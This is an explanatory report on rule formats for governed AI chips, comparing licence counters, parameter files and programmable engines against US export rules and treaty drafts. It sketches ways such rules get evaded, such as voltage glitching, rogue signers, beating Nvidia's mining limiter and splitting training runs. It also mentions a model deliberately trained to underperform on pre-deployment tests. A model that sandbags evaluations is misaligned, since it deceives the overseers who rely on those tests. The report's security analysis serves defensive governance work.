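# Rule languages for governed AI chips: how expressive policies enlarge the trusted computing base

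## What an on-chip rule is and what must be trusted to enforce it

An on-chip rule is a condition that an AI chip checks for itself, together with what the chip does when the condition fails. For example, a rule might let a chip run for ninety days, then stop it until a new licence arrives. Interest in such rules arose because export controls, the laws that limit who may buy advanced chips, act mainly at the moment of sale. After that, the seller and the government know little about where a chip goes and less about what it computes. A chip that enforced the rule itself would remain under control after the sale. If it also accepted new rules, it could apply the terms of a treaty negotiated after it left the factory.

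A chip that accepts new rules needs a notation for them and code to read it, and code has bugs. Someone who finds the right bug may be able to switch a rule off or do worse, because the code that enforces the rules usually has more power over the chip than anything else running there. Supporting more kinds of rule takes more code, which leaves more room for bugs.

A *policy*, or rule, is the condition plus the response. The *rule format* is the notation used to send policies to the chip, ranging from a single number to a full program. *Expressiveness* is the range of policies a format can represent without a change to the chip's firmware. The *evaluator* is the code or circuit that applies a policy and returns a decision. In the ninety-day rule, elapsed time is the *input* (what the chip measures), "less than" is the *predicate* (the test) and ninety days is the *parameter* (the number in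 the test).

### The parts of a governed chip

An *AI accelerator* is a processor designed to do the matrix arithmetic behind training and running AI models very fast. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the familiar example. Like most electronics, an accelerator depends on *firmware*, the low-level code that starts the device and manages its memory, power and connections. A *signature check* lets the device establish who vouched for a piece of code or a message. The sender uses a private key to compute a tag from the exact contents, and the device uses the matching public key to confirm that the tag fits. If even one bit of the contents changes, the check fails. *Secure boot* performs this check at start-up so that the device runs only firmware its maker has signed. In *attestation*, the device signs a statement about which firmware and policy it is running, which others can verify remotely.

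These are ordinary techniques, and none of them is a rule about how the chip may be used. Secure boot blocks unauthorized firmware but doesn't protect against mistakes in the manufacturer's own firmware.

The most general proposal for putting rules on top of these parts is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, set it out for ARIA, a British government research funder. Each accelerator and its memory would sit inside a *secure enclosure*, a physical barrier that detects tampering. The enclosure would also hold a *guarantee processor*, an open-source processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read everything going in or out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can, as an option, blow microscopic fuses so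 that the accelerator never works again. (The designers keep that circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it from a distance.)

The guarantee processor's firmware could enforce a ruleset. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states might have the power to set it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that the device accepts an update to the ruleset if and only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. Those parties are the chip's *signers*.

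Petrie and colleagues describe rule changes as arriving with regular firmware updates. New firmware can express anything a processor can compute, so expressiveness is hardly a problem under that plan, but the signers would have to audit all the firmware again before trusting it each time a rule changed. With a separate rule format, a rule is data that unchanging firmware reads. The signers then avoid the repeated audit, but the firmware needs an evaluator that can handle every rule it might receive.

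Nobody has deployed a programmable rule engine of this kind on an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. Petrie and Aarne aimed at large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to displace the others in frontier AI development. They were therefore interested in add-on hardware and in firmware changes to existing chips. The industry's tools in December 2026 are more limited. Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell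 Chip Sales to China*, but tracking processors is a much weaker form of control than stopping them.

### The law in December 2026

The American bill closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then began working to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last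 approval that the Act and two other chip bills needed to be included in the final text. Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), published the next day, reported that the text was expected within the week and that Congress had not yet passed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version of the Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether smugglers have diverted the chip. On-site audits or inventories would qualify. So would periodic attestations, which in the Act are statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, not the signed device messages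 described above. A third option is a ping, in which the chip answers a trusted server and the delay in the answer limits how far away the chip can be. Commerce may also accept other mechanisms that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

All of these detect diversion, and none needs a chip that refuses to compute. Under one clause, nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, though Commerce keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. So the Act would create a market for trustworthy measurements on chips but very little demand for expressive rules. It touches the central trade-off in one place, where it would require Commerce to assess stronger mechanisms two years after enactment, including their potential to introduce new vulnerabilities in the chips that carry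 them.

The bill's deadline has grown from 180 days in the 2025 version to one year, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee's text required Commerce to demand reports when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, but Huizenga's text softened this to "may". The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

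### The trusted computing base

In 1972 James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He proposed a *reference monitor*, a single component that decides whether to allow each attempt by a program to reach data. For its rules to hold, any implementation must meet three requirements. Programs must not be able to bypass it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

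The US Department of Defense built on this in its 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. It defined the *trusted computing base*, or TCB, as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms in a system that are responsible for enforcing the security policy. A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the rule, whether or not it deserves confidence. Under the Orange Book's definition, correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, which matters a good deal when the administrators are rival governments. For B3, the second-highest grade, designers had to keep any code the policy did not need out of the TCB.

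FlexHEG fits most of Anderson's conditions fairly well. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock" design, which places the guarantee processor directly on the accelerator's data path, so work cannot bypass it and the accelerator's internals are no longer part of the TCB. The enclosure is meant to prevent tampering. But hardware cannot ensure that the enforcement mechanism is small, because its size depends on how much code the rules need.

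### Two rules compared

A very simple rule is that the chip must stop after N clock cycles unless licensed. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, and a *licence* is a signed message that lets this particular chip run for N more of them. If the chip ticks two billion times a second and each licence grants ninety days, N is about 1.6 × 10^16, which fits in a 54-bit counter. The chip adds one to the counter at each tick, compares the count with N, and cuts off the arithmetic units when the two match. When a licence arrives, the chip checks the signature and, if it is valid, resets the counter to zero.

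The TCB for this rule includes the counter, the memory that keeps its value without power (otherwise each restart would renew the licence), the comparison, and the switch that cuts off the arithmetic units. It also includes the signature check, the public key stored beside it, and some record of past licences, so that the owner cannot use the same message twice. Outside the chip, it includes the signer's private key and whoever guards it. If the chip does any of this in firmware, the TCB also includes that firmware, secure boot and the maker's signing key. The list is still short, and the rule format is a single number. The chip does not need a trustworthy calendar, since an owner who slows the clock only spreads the same work over more days.

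The rule does not distinguish between kinds of work, so ninety days spent on weather forecasting use up a licence as fast as ninety days spent on a forbidden model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the signer issue the next licence only after auditors have received evidence that recent use met the agreed conditions. People and ordinary computers then make the complicated judgement off the chip, and the chip still only has to count.

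Now let the rule be "no training run above 10^26 operations", where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need some three thousand years to do that many. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days. So no chip can apply this rule from its own counter, and the list of things to trust grows in several directions:

- The chip has to count operations instead of ticks, which means deciding whether an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.
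- It has to tell training apart from the everyday running of a finished model.
- The total has to follow the model. A developer may save a half-trained model on Friday and resume on Monday, on different chips.
- The chips have to exchange totals in messages that nobody can forge, so every chip in the cluster, with its keys, enters the TCB of all the others. One chip with a stolen key can report zero.

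Even then, Petrie and colleagues offer a verifiable claim only about training on a particular set of flexHEG devices, so work done on chips outside that set isn't counted.

Expressiveness causes only part of this growth in the trusted computing base. A fixed circuit with no rule format would need the same counters and messages between chips to enforce a limit of 10^26, because they supply the inputs. The rule format adds more components once the signers want to change what counts as training, or which runs are exempt, without new firmware. The chip then needs a parser to read incoming rules, an evaluator general enough to apply them and, if the rules are programs, a *program checker* that inspects each one before it runs. A designer can often reduce what the inputs require without changing what the rule format requires, or vice versa.

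### Three attackers

A remote intruder has no physical access to the chip and reaches it over a network or through software that somebody runs on it. Code that reads messages from outside is the natural target. A rule format with nested conditions gives the intruder much more to exploit than a licence of fixed length and layout, which offers little. A flaw in shared firmware is present in every chip that runs it, so the damage grows with the number of chips.

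The chip's owner has physical possession of it and as much time as he likes. He can cut its power, keep it offline and refuse its updates. He can also attack it physically. Petrie and Aarne describe how disturbing the supply voltage during secure boot can make an unprotected device accept an invalid signature. They distinguish owners who want to cheat unnoticed from owners who do not care who knows. An enclosure that shows marks of tampering is enough to deter the first kind and to make reports about past use trustworthy. But a rule such as "stop after N cycles" restricts future use, so enforcing it against an openly defiant owner requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator before he gets through.

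An attacker may be one of the signers, whose messages pass every check described so far because they carry valid signatures. Under the clock-cycle rule, a rogue signer can withhold licences or issue too many, but either is easy to detect once people compare records. If rules are programs, the signer can propose one that behaves well in every test but halts a rival's data centre on a chosen date, or one that exploits a bug in the evaluator. Requiring several signatures helps only if the other signers can understand what they are signing. A chip maker that signs firmware is also a signer, which is why Petrie and Aarne want third parties to be able to check the system for backdoors and deliberate flaws.

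### Who needs expressive rules, and who pays

Parties need expressive rules when they expect to agree on something later but cannot yet say what. Treaty governments have this need because chips stay in use for years. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A regulator who only wants to know where chips are needs almost no expressiveness. The burden of expressive rules falls largely on other people. The guarantee processor handles all of a chip owner's data, so a bug in it exposes the owner's models. Owners also face false alarms and pay for the hardware (Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in cost ordinarily, 5% to satisfy regulations and perhaps 20% with high-level political backing). The chip maker has to handle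 audits and patches. If an exploit breaks a rule on all chips at once, it harms every signer who relied on that rule, including the governments that asked for flexibility. Designers therefore have to decide how much of a future agreement the chip itself must be able to express, and how much the signers can settle among themselves and send to it as a plain licence.

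## Listing the treaty and export rules a chip would have to express

Governments have now written or drafted enough rules to test a rule format against, and these rules are the best available guide to what governments will want in 2030. If a format designed in 2022 could have expressed every later change in US chip law, we could reasonably expect it to cope with the next few years.

### Ten test rules

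The ten rules below follow Petrie and colleagues' sketches of what a flexHEG device might check. Most of the numbers are illustrative, but a few come from a law or a treaty draft. Several rows refer to a model's *weights*, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

| Rule | Input | Predicate | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Time for a signed message to reach a trusted landmark and return | Less than | 10 milliseconds; list of landmarks |
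| Licence expiry | Clock ticks since the last licence | Less than | 90 days' worth |
| Usage cap | Operations by this chip since the last licence | Less than | 4 × 10^21 |
| Cluster size | Number of chips in the group; bandwidth leaving the group | Both less than | 16 chips; 1 gigabit a second |
| Communication partners | Public key of the device at the other end | On the list | List of keys |
| Training-compute cap | Operations spent on the model so far, on all chips | Less than | 10^26 |
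| Weights confined to approved devices | The model's operation total; the recipient's public key | If the total is over the limit, recipient on the list | 10^25; list of keys |
| Evaluation before deployment | Signed test result for this exact model | Signer on the list, and score less than | Testers' keys; danger score |
| Ban on a class of workload | Pattern of arithmetic, memory use and traffic | Resembles the class | Description of the class; confidence level |
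| Restriction by user | Credential that comes with the job | On the list | List of approved customers |

The location rule works by timing a chip's answer to a landmark, a trusted server at a known address. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. The owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. To make the chip seem closer, he would have to steal its signing key and answer from somewhere nearer the landmark. Petrie and colleagues expect the measurement to be good enough to tell one country from another. They also note that whoever runs the landmarks can switch off a chip by ignoring it. A location rule therefore gives the landmark operator much the same power as a licence, unless the chips send their messages anonymously or accept landmarks run by several states.

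A usage cap requires a count of operations. A chip running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 7.8 × 10^21 operations in ninety days, so the cap in the table would let the owner run it roughly half the time. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and traffic between chips. But engineers built them for debugging, firmware can access them, and he considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner.

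The training-compute cap needs the running total that chips would pass to one another. The rule on weights uses the same total, and the chip enforces the rule by encrypting the weights so that only an approved device can read them. The evaluation rule only requires the chip to match a signed result to the model it is about to run. The weak point is the test itself, because a developer may deliberately train a model to do badly on it. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

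In the predicate column, nine of the ten rules need only "less than" and "on the list", sometimes joined by an "and" or an "if". A format with those four elements would be tiny compared with a programming language. The tenth rule, a ban on a class of workload, is harder to express because checking whether a workload "resembles" that class takes an entire program.

### A deployed rule that had to recognise its target

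Nvidia has sold chips with a rule of this kind. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for games. That February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the pattern of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half without slowing games. From May, it sold more models with the same restriction under the label Lite Hash Rate.

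Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. Within about three weeks of the launch, Nvidia itself published a test driver without the restriction, and the cards accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. Later that year, mining programs recovered part of the lost speed by keeping the detector from triggering fully, and in May 2022 one of them recovered all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the rule no longer served a purpose.

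The limiter failed once because the party everyone had to trust made a release mistake, and once through evasion. Yet mining was an easy workload to detect, because every Ethereum miner had to run the same published algorithm exactly or the network would reject the result. AI training has no such required algorithm, so a developer who wants to disguise it has far more room to change the pattern.

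Ansari cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and memory traffic, in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. He found no systematic test against people who were. Even without evasion, most of the jobs such a classifier stops could be lawful. Suppose it errs on 5% of jobs of either kind, and one job in a hundred belongs to the banned class. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would catch 95 of the 100 banned ones and stop 495 lawful ones, so about five in six of the stopped jobs would be lawful.

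### US chip rules from 2022 to 2026

Suppose a chip had started in 2022 with no rules and had to follow every change since. Those changes show which parts of a rule format governments would have used. Some need only a new parameter (a different number or a longer list). Others need a new predicate or a new input. The rest depend on a fact the chip cannot observe. Each change is counted once, under its hardest part. Rules about chipmaking equipment and factories are left out because they apply before a finished chip exists.

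| Date | Change | What the chip would need |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for fast, well-connected chips going to China | New input: location |
| October 2022 | Licences for chips going into Chinese supercomputers | New input: cluster size |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces link speed | New predicate |
| October 2023 | More than forty further countries | New parameter |
| October 2023 | Buyers with a parent company in an embargoed country | Cannot observe |
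| January 2025 | Licences for most of the world | New parameter |
| January 2025 | Ceilings on computing power per country | Cannot observe |
| January 2025 | Control on closed weights above 10^26 operations | New input: training total |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the January 2025 framework | New parameter |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | New parameter |
| January 2026 | Shipments to China may not exceed half of US sales | Cannot observe |
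| January 2026 | Buyers must screen remote users | Cannot observe |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Cannot observe |
| November 2026 | Exemption for commercial recommender systems | Cannot observe |
| November 2026 | Five more countries | New parameter |
| November 2026 | Exception there for US-owned companies | Cannot observe |

Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) summarises the October 2022 package from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The package covered chips that passed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links to other chips. The rules express processing power as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, a figure now called *total processing performance*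 (TPP). The factory can store a chip's rated speed, so the chip only had to measure its location.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links that fell just below the second threshold. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density reached 5.92. That stopped buyers from getting the same computing power from many small, dense chips. A format that stored only numerical limits could not have expressed the new rule, which needs a division and an "or". This is the only entry in the table where a richer predicate language would have helped, and it would have helped only slightly. Neither the TPP nor the area changes after manufacture, so the seller can do the calculation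 once and store the result on the chip.

The other important 2023 change concerned ownership, which a chip's sensors cannot detect. Since 17 November 2023, a buyer anywhere in the world has needed a licence if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this rule.

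The diffusion framework of January 2025 was the most ambitious of the series. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) lists licence requirements for most countries and the first controls on unpublished model weights. The weight controls began at 10^26 training operations, so this was the only US export rule to need a running total that follows a model from chip to chip. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the framework, two days before companies had to comply. Formal removal took another eighteen months. A manufacturer that had built the 10^26 limit into its circuits would have been left with expensive hardware for a rule that nobody applied, but one signed message could have removed the limit from a chip that stored it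 as data.

In January 2026, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. This is a simple change for a chip that waits for a licence, since some licences will now arrive that would not have before. The conditions are harder to express. The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker ships to US customers, and the evidence for this is in the maker's sales records. It also requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

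Remote access was a legal gap as well as a technical one. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap from 19 November. An overseas data centre needs a licence for its chips if it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in an embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a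 network count as one.

A geofence is about the easiest rule to put on a chip, but it would have done nothing here, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers, would also be hard to express as a chip rule. A chip might be able to detect the usual structure of such a system, but whether the system is commercial depends on the business using it.

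The tally for the US rules is five new parameters, one new predicate, three new inputs and seven facts that the chip cannot observe. Another reader could reasonably classify an entry or two differently, for example by treating recommender systems as a matter of recognising workloads, but many entries would have to change category before predicates became the bottleneck.

These rules may be limited evidence, because BIS wrote them for exporters and their lawyers, who can check ownership papers, and had no chips that could check anything else. If programmable chips had been on the market, officials might have written rules to suit them. Treaty drafts are a useful second sample because their writers had monitoring technology in mind.

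### Treaty drafts and the European threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to report those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban *post-training*, the further training of an already capable model, above 10^23 operations. Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside those facilities, would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

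A chip that could already follow the US rules would need only new parameters for the 10^24 ban and the 16-chip threshold. The reporting band needs a new predicate, because it sets a range instead of a single limit, and a response other than stopping. The post-training limit needs a new input, because the chip has to separate the operations performed since some starting model from those performed before. A chip could not enforce the draft's restriction on research into better training methods, much of which happens on paper or in small experiments, or apply its exceptions for fields such as medicine.

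Two proposals of late 2026 for slowing AI development would measure other quantities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own figures and a list of drawbacks. A chip would need the loss as a new input, presumably by running the model on an agreed text, and the loss would not measure what later training adds. The second proposal would reduce the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives example disclosures in which that share falls from 66% to 20%. The companies would label their own workloads. Dean and Larsen do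 not think this basic method would withstand serious attempts to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Capabilities and safety experiments may be the same arithmetic to a chip, so this share belongs with the things a chip cannot observe.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 operations, and its developer then takes on extra duties. The Commission can amend this threshold, and a chip enforcing it would then need a new parameter value. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses use it, which a chip cannot observe.

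| | New parameter | New predicate | New input | Cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, 2022–2026 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Treaty and pacing drafts, EU Act | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The second sample is small and hand-picked, but its results were much like the first's. Eight of the 26 changes would work with a plain format of numbers and lists, and two need a somewhat richer one. Five need new measurements, which no rule language can supply, although a format can leave room to name them later.

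### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

Changing a parameter is the easy case technically, but someone has to do it in time. At almost the same time as Kaplan's article appeared, on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

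Based on what Anthropic has now disclosed, the diffusion framework's control on weights would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models, had it survived. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 may still cover many of them, but Ansari describes it as static in a field where the computing power behind leading models had been doubling about every six months. He cites advice to raise it to 10^26, which would also have let most of those models through. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had already reported Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

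A fixed threshold for training operations can go wrong in two ways. As hardware gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed it, and officials are tempted to raise it. But officials ought to lower it as training methods improve, because a capable model then needs fewer operations. Both trends have been happening at once.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The worry is that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. In reply, a commenter called Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guessed that improvements in 2026 were worth about a factor of three, so that a model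 that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take 10^26. If he is right, a cap that stayed at 10^26 became three times as lax within a year, without anyone changing a word of it.

Nesov also had trouble with the unit, because Nvidia's Rubin chips, he wrote, are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Two runs on the same machines for the same month could then differ more than fourfold in total operations, depending on the number format. The US export rules partly avoid this by weighting each operation by its bits. A bare threshold of "10^25 operations" does not, so anyone who turns it into a parameter also has to specify the weighting.

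Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect and want treaty parties to monitor and renegotiate them. Updating a number on a chip is easy if the signers can agree on the new one. If they can't, an expiring ruleset at least forces them to decide, whereas a permanent one would leave the old limit in place as it became less meaningful every year. If operation counts stop tracking capability altogether, no new number will help, and the rule needs another input, such as the test results in the evaluation rule.

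### End use that the chip cannot see

Eleven of the 26 changes depend on facts outside the chip. The flexHEG designers, Petrie and colleagues, acknowledge this problem with the example of a model that searches a computer system for vulnerabilities. The work is the same whether the customer means to repair them or exploit them. A device can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computation itself differs, and the designers say their proposal partly rests on the hope that researchers will learn to describe such differences. They list the real beneficiary of a workload among the things a device cannot verify.

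A more expressive rule language would not remove this limit, because it gives the signers more ways to use the measurements without adding new ones. If a lawful job and an unlawful one produce identical measurements, every evaluator will return the same result for both, whether it compares two numbers or runs an elaborate program.

The designers also describe a way to exploit this limitation. In a *mixture of experts*, several neural networks each handle part of the input and barely communicate. A developer could train each network as a separate small model that stays under the limit, then join them. The chips would have no straightforward way to detect the larger system. Petrie and colleagues think the smaller parts would perform worse, which would limit the gain. They suggest lower thresholds along with reports to a regulator, who could look for many similar runs at the same time.

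That last suggestion, like an audit before each new licence, leaves the judgement to people off the chip, and it is the practical answer to most of the eleven. For the November rule, an exporter or licensing officer would trace who owns the customer, and the signer would issue a licence or credential if the customer was approved. The chip would then need only a signature check and a list of keys to enforce the restriction by user. This arrangement depends on how well people trace ownership, and their findings can go out of date. If a data centre took on a Chinese tenant the week after receiving a ninety-day licence, the chip would go on working for up to twelve more weeks before the signer could refuse to renew it.

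## Choosing a rule format, from fixed licence counters to programmable engines

A list of approved keys and a signature check are enough to enforce a decision that a licensing officer has already made. If the signers want the chip to make more of the decision itself, they need a format that can express more of the rule. The options range from a circuit that nobody can alter after manufacture to a processor that will run almost anything the signers send it. The table lists five formats and what each adds to the trusted computing base beyond the format above it. It assumes the chip already has the measurements each rule needs, and it leaves out what obtaining them requires.

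| Format | What it can state from the ten test rules | What it adds to the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed counter in hardware | Licence expiry or the usage cap, depending on what the circuit counts | Counter, signature check, built-in public key, cut-off switch |
| Signed file of parameters | Nine rules, each only in the form the maker built in | Firmware, secure boot, code to read the file, memory for the current file and a record of old ones |
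| Table of preset predicates | The same nine, and new combinations of their inputs and tests | Code to step through the rows and settle conflicts between them |
| Restricted decision language | Nine rules with formulas for limits, and a crude version of the workload ban | Parser for nested conditions, arithmetic, limits on size and depth |
| General bytecode or new firmware | All ten, though the workload ban still depends on what the chip can measure | For bytecode: interpreter, program checker, limits on time and memory, barriers around the program. For firmware: every line of each new version |

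### A counter that nobody can reprogram

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes what a minimal licence counter might look like in silicon. The design would place thousands of "security blocks" across each AI chip, each controlling a small operation the chip cannot do without, such as an addition or a switch that routes data left or right. Each block would power on with an allowance of zero and generate a *nonce*, a random number meant for a single use. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, who signs a licence that works only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit and tops up its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it lets through, and blocks further operations when the allowance reaches zero.

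A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for the signature check. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

The TCB is unusually small, partly because the nonces let a block work without a record of past licences. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 10^-25. A block also stores no secret that an attacker could extract. Each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted, so the firmware that carries nonces and licences around the chip isn't part of the TCB. Faulty firmware could lose a licence and stop the chip, but it couldn't forge one.

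To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits packed in beside them. This is a good defence against someone with a laboratory and a few chips, but much less so against a design mistake, because ten thousand copies of a faulty circuit share the same fault and nobody can patch them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several block designs on one chip, with different cryptography in some and none in others. The public key cannot be changed either, so anyone who steals the matching private key could permanently unlock every chip that trusts it. To limit this risk, he would give different batches of chips different keys and require several parties to cooperate to use a private key.

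### From one number to a file of them

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had described a licence, delivered as a firmware update, that might also work on chips already sold. The licence is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles, the ID of one chip, a serial number and a signature. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which is about six days' work at two billion cycles a second. The chip accepts the file if the ID is its own, the serial number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is sensible (not negative, for instance) and the signature is valid. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the design would probably be simpler than Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish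 between workloads.

Faster deployment requires more trust. The regulator's public key now sits in the firmware, so whoever holds the chip maker's signing key can replace it. An owner can also exploit a flaw in any signed release until they move past that release. The chip also needs a record of used licences that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burns one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years on weekly licences. Signers who want short licences so they can react quickly would use up the fuses before the chip wore out.

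Intel has sold a licensing system of this general kind, Intel On Demand. According to Intel's product page, it let buyers of fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors unlock circuits already in the chip, either permanently or on a pay-per-use basis. The buyer first loads a certificate for a key and then an activation file, which the hardware checks with that key, according to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation.

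The format that Intel (2022) published is much larger than four fields, although the rule it supports is hardly more complicated than "this feature is on". A licence has a type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit ID, the processor's number, a revision number and a count of the entries that follow. There is one 32-byte entry for each bundle of features. The firmware uses four bytes of each entry and ignores the other 28, which leaves room for later additions. The licence also needs usage counters for the metered features, certificates that report on the licences and the meters, a cap on failed attempts between restarts, and warnings as the memory that stores the licences approaches its limit on updates.

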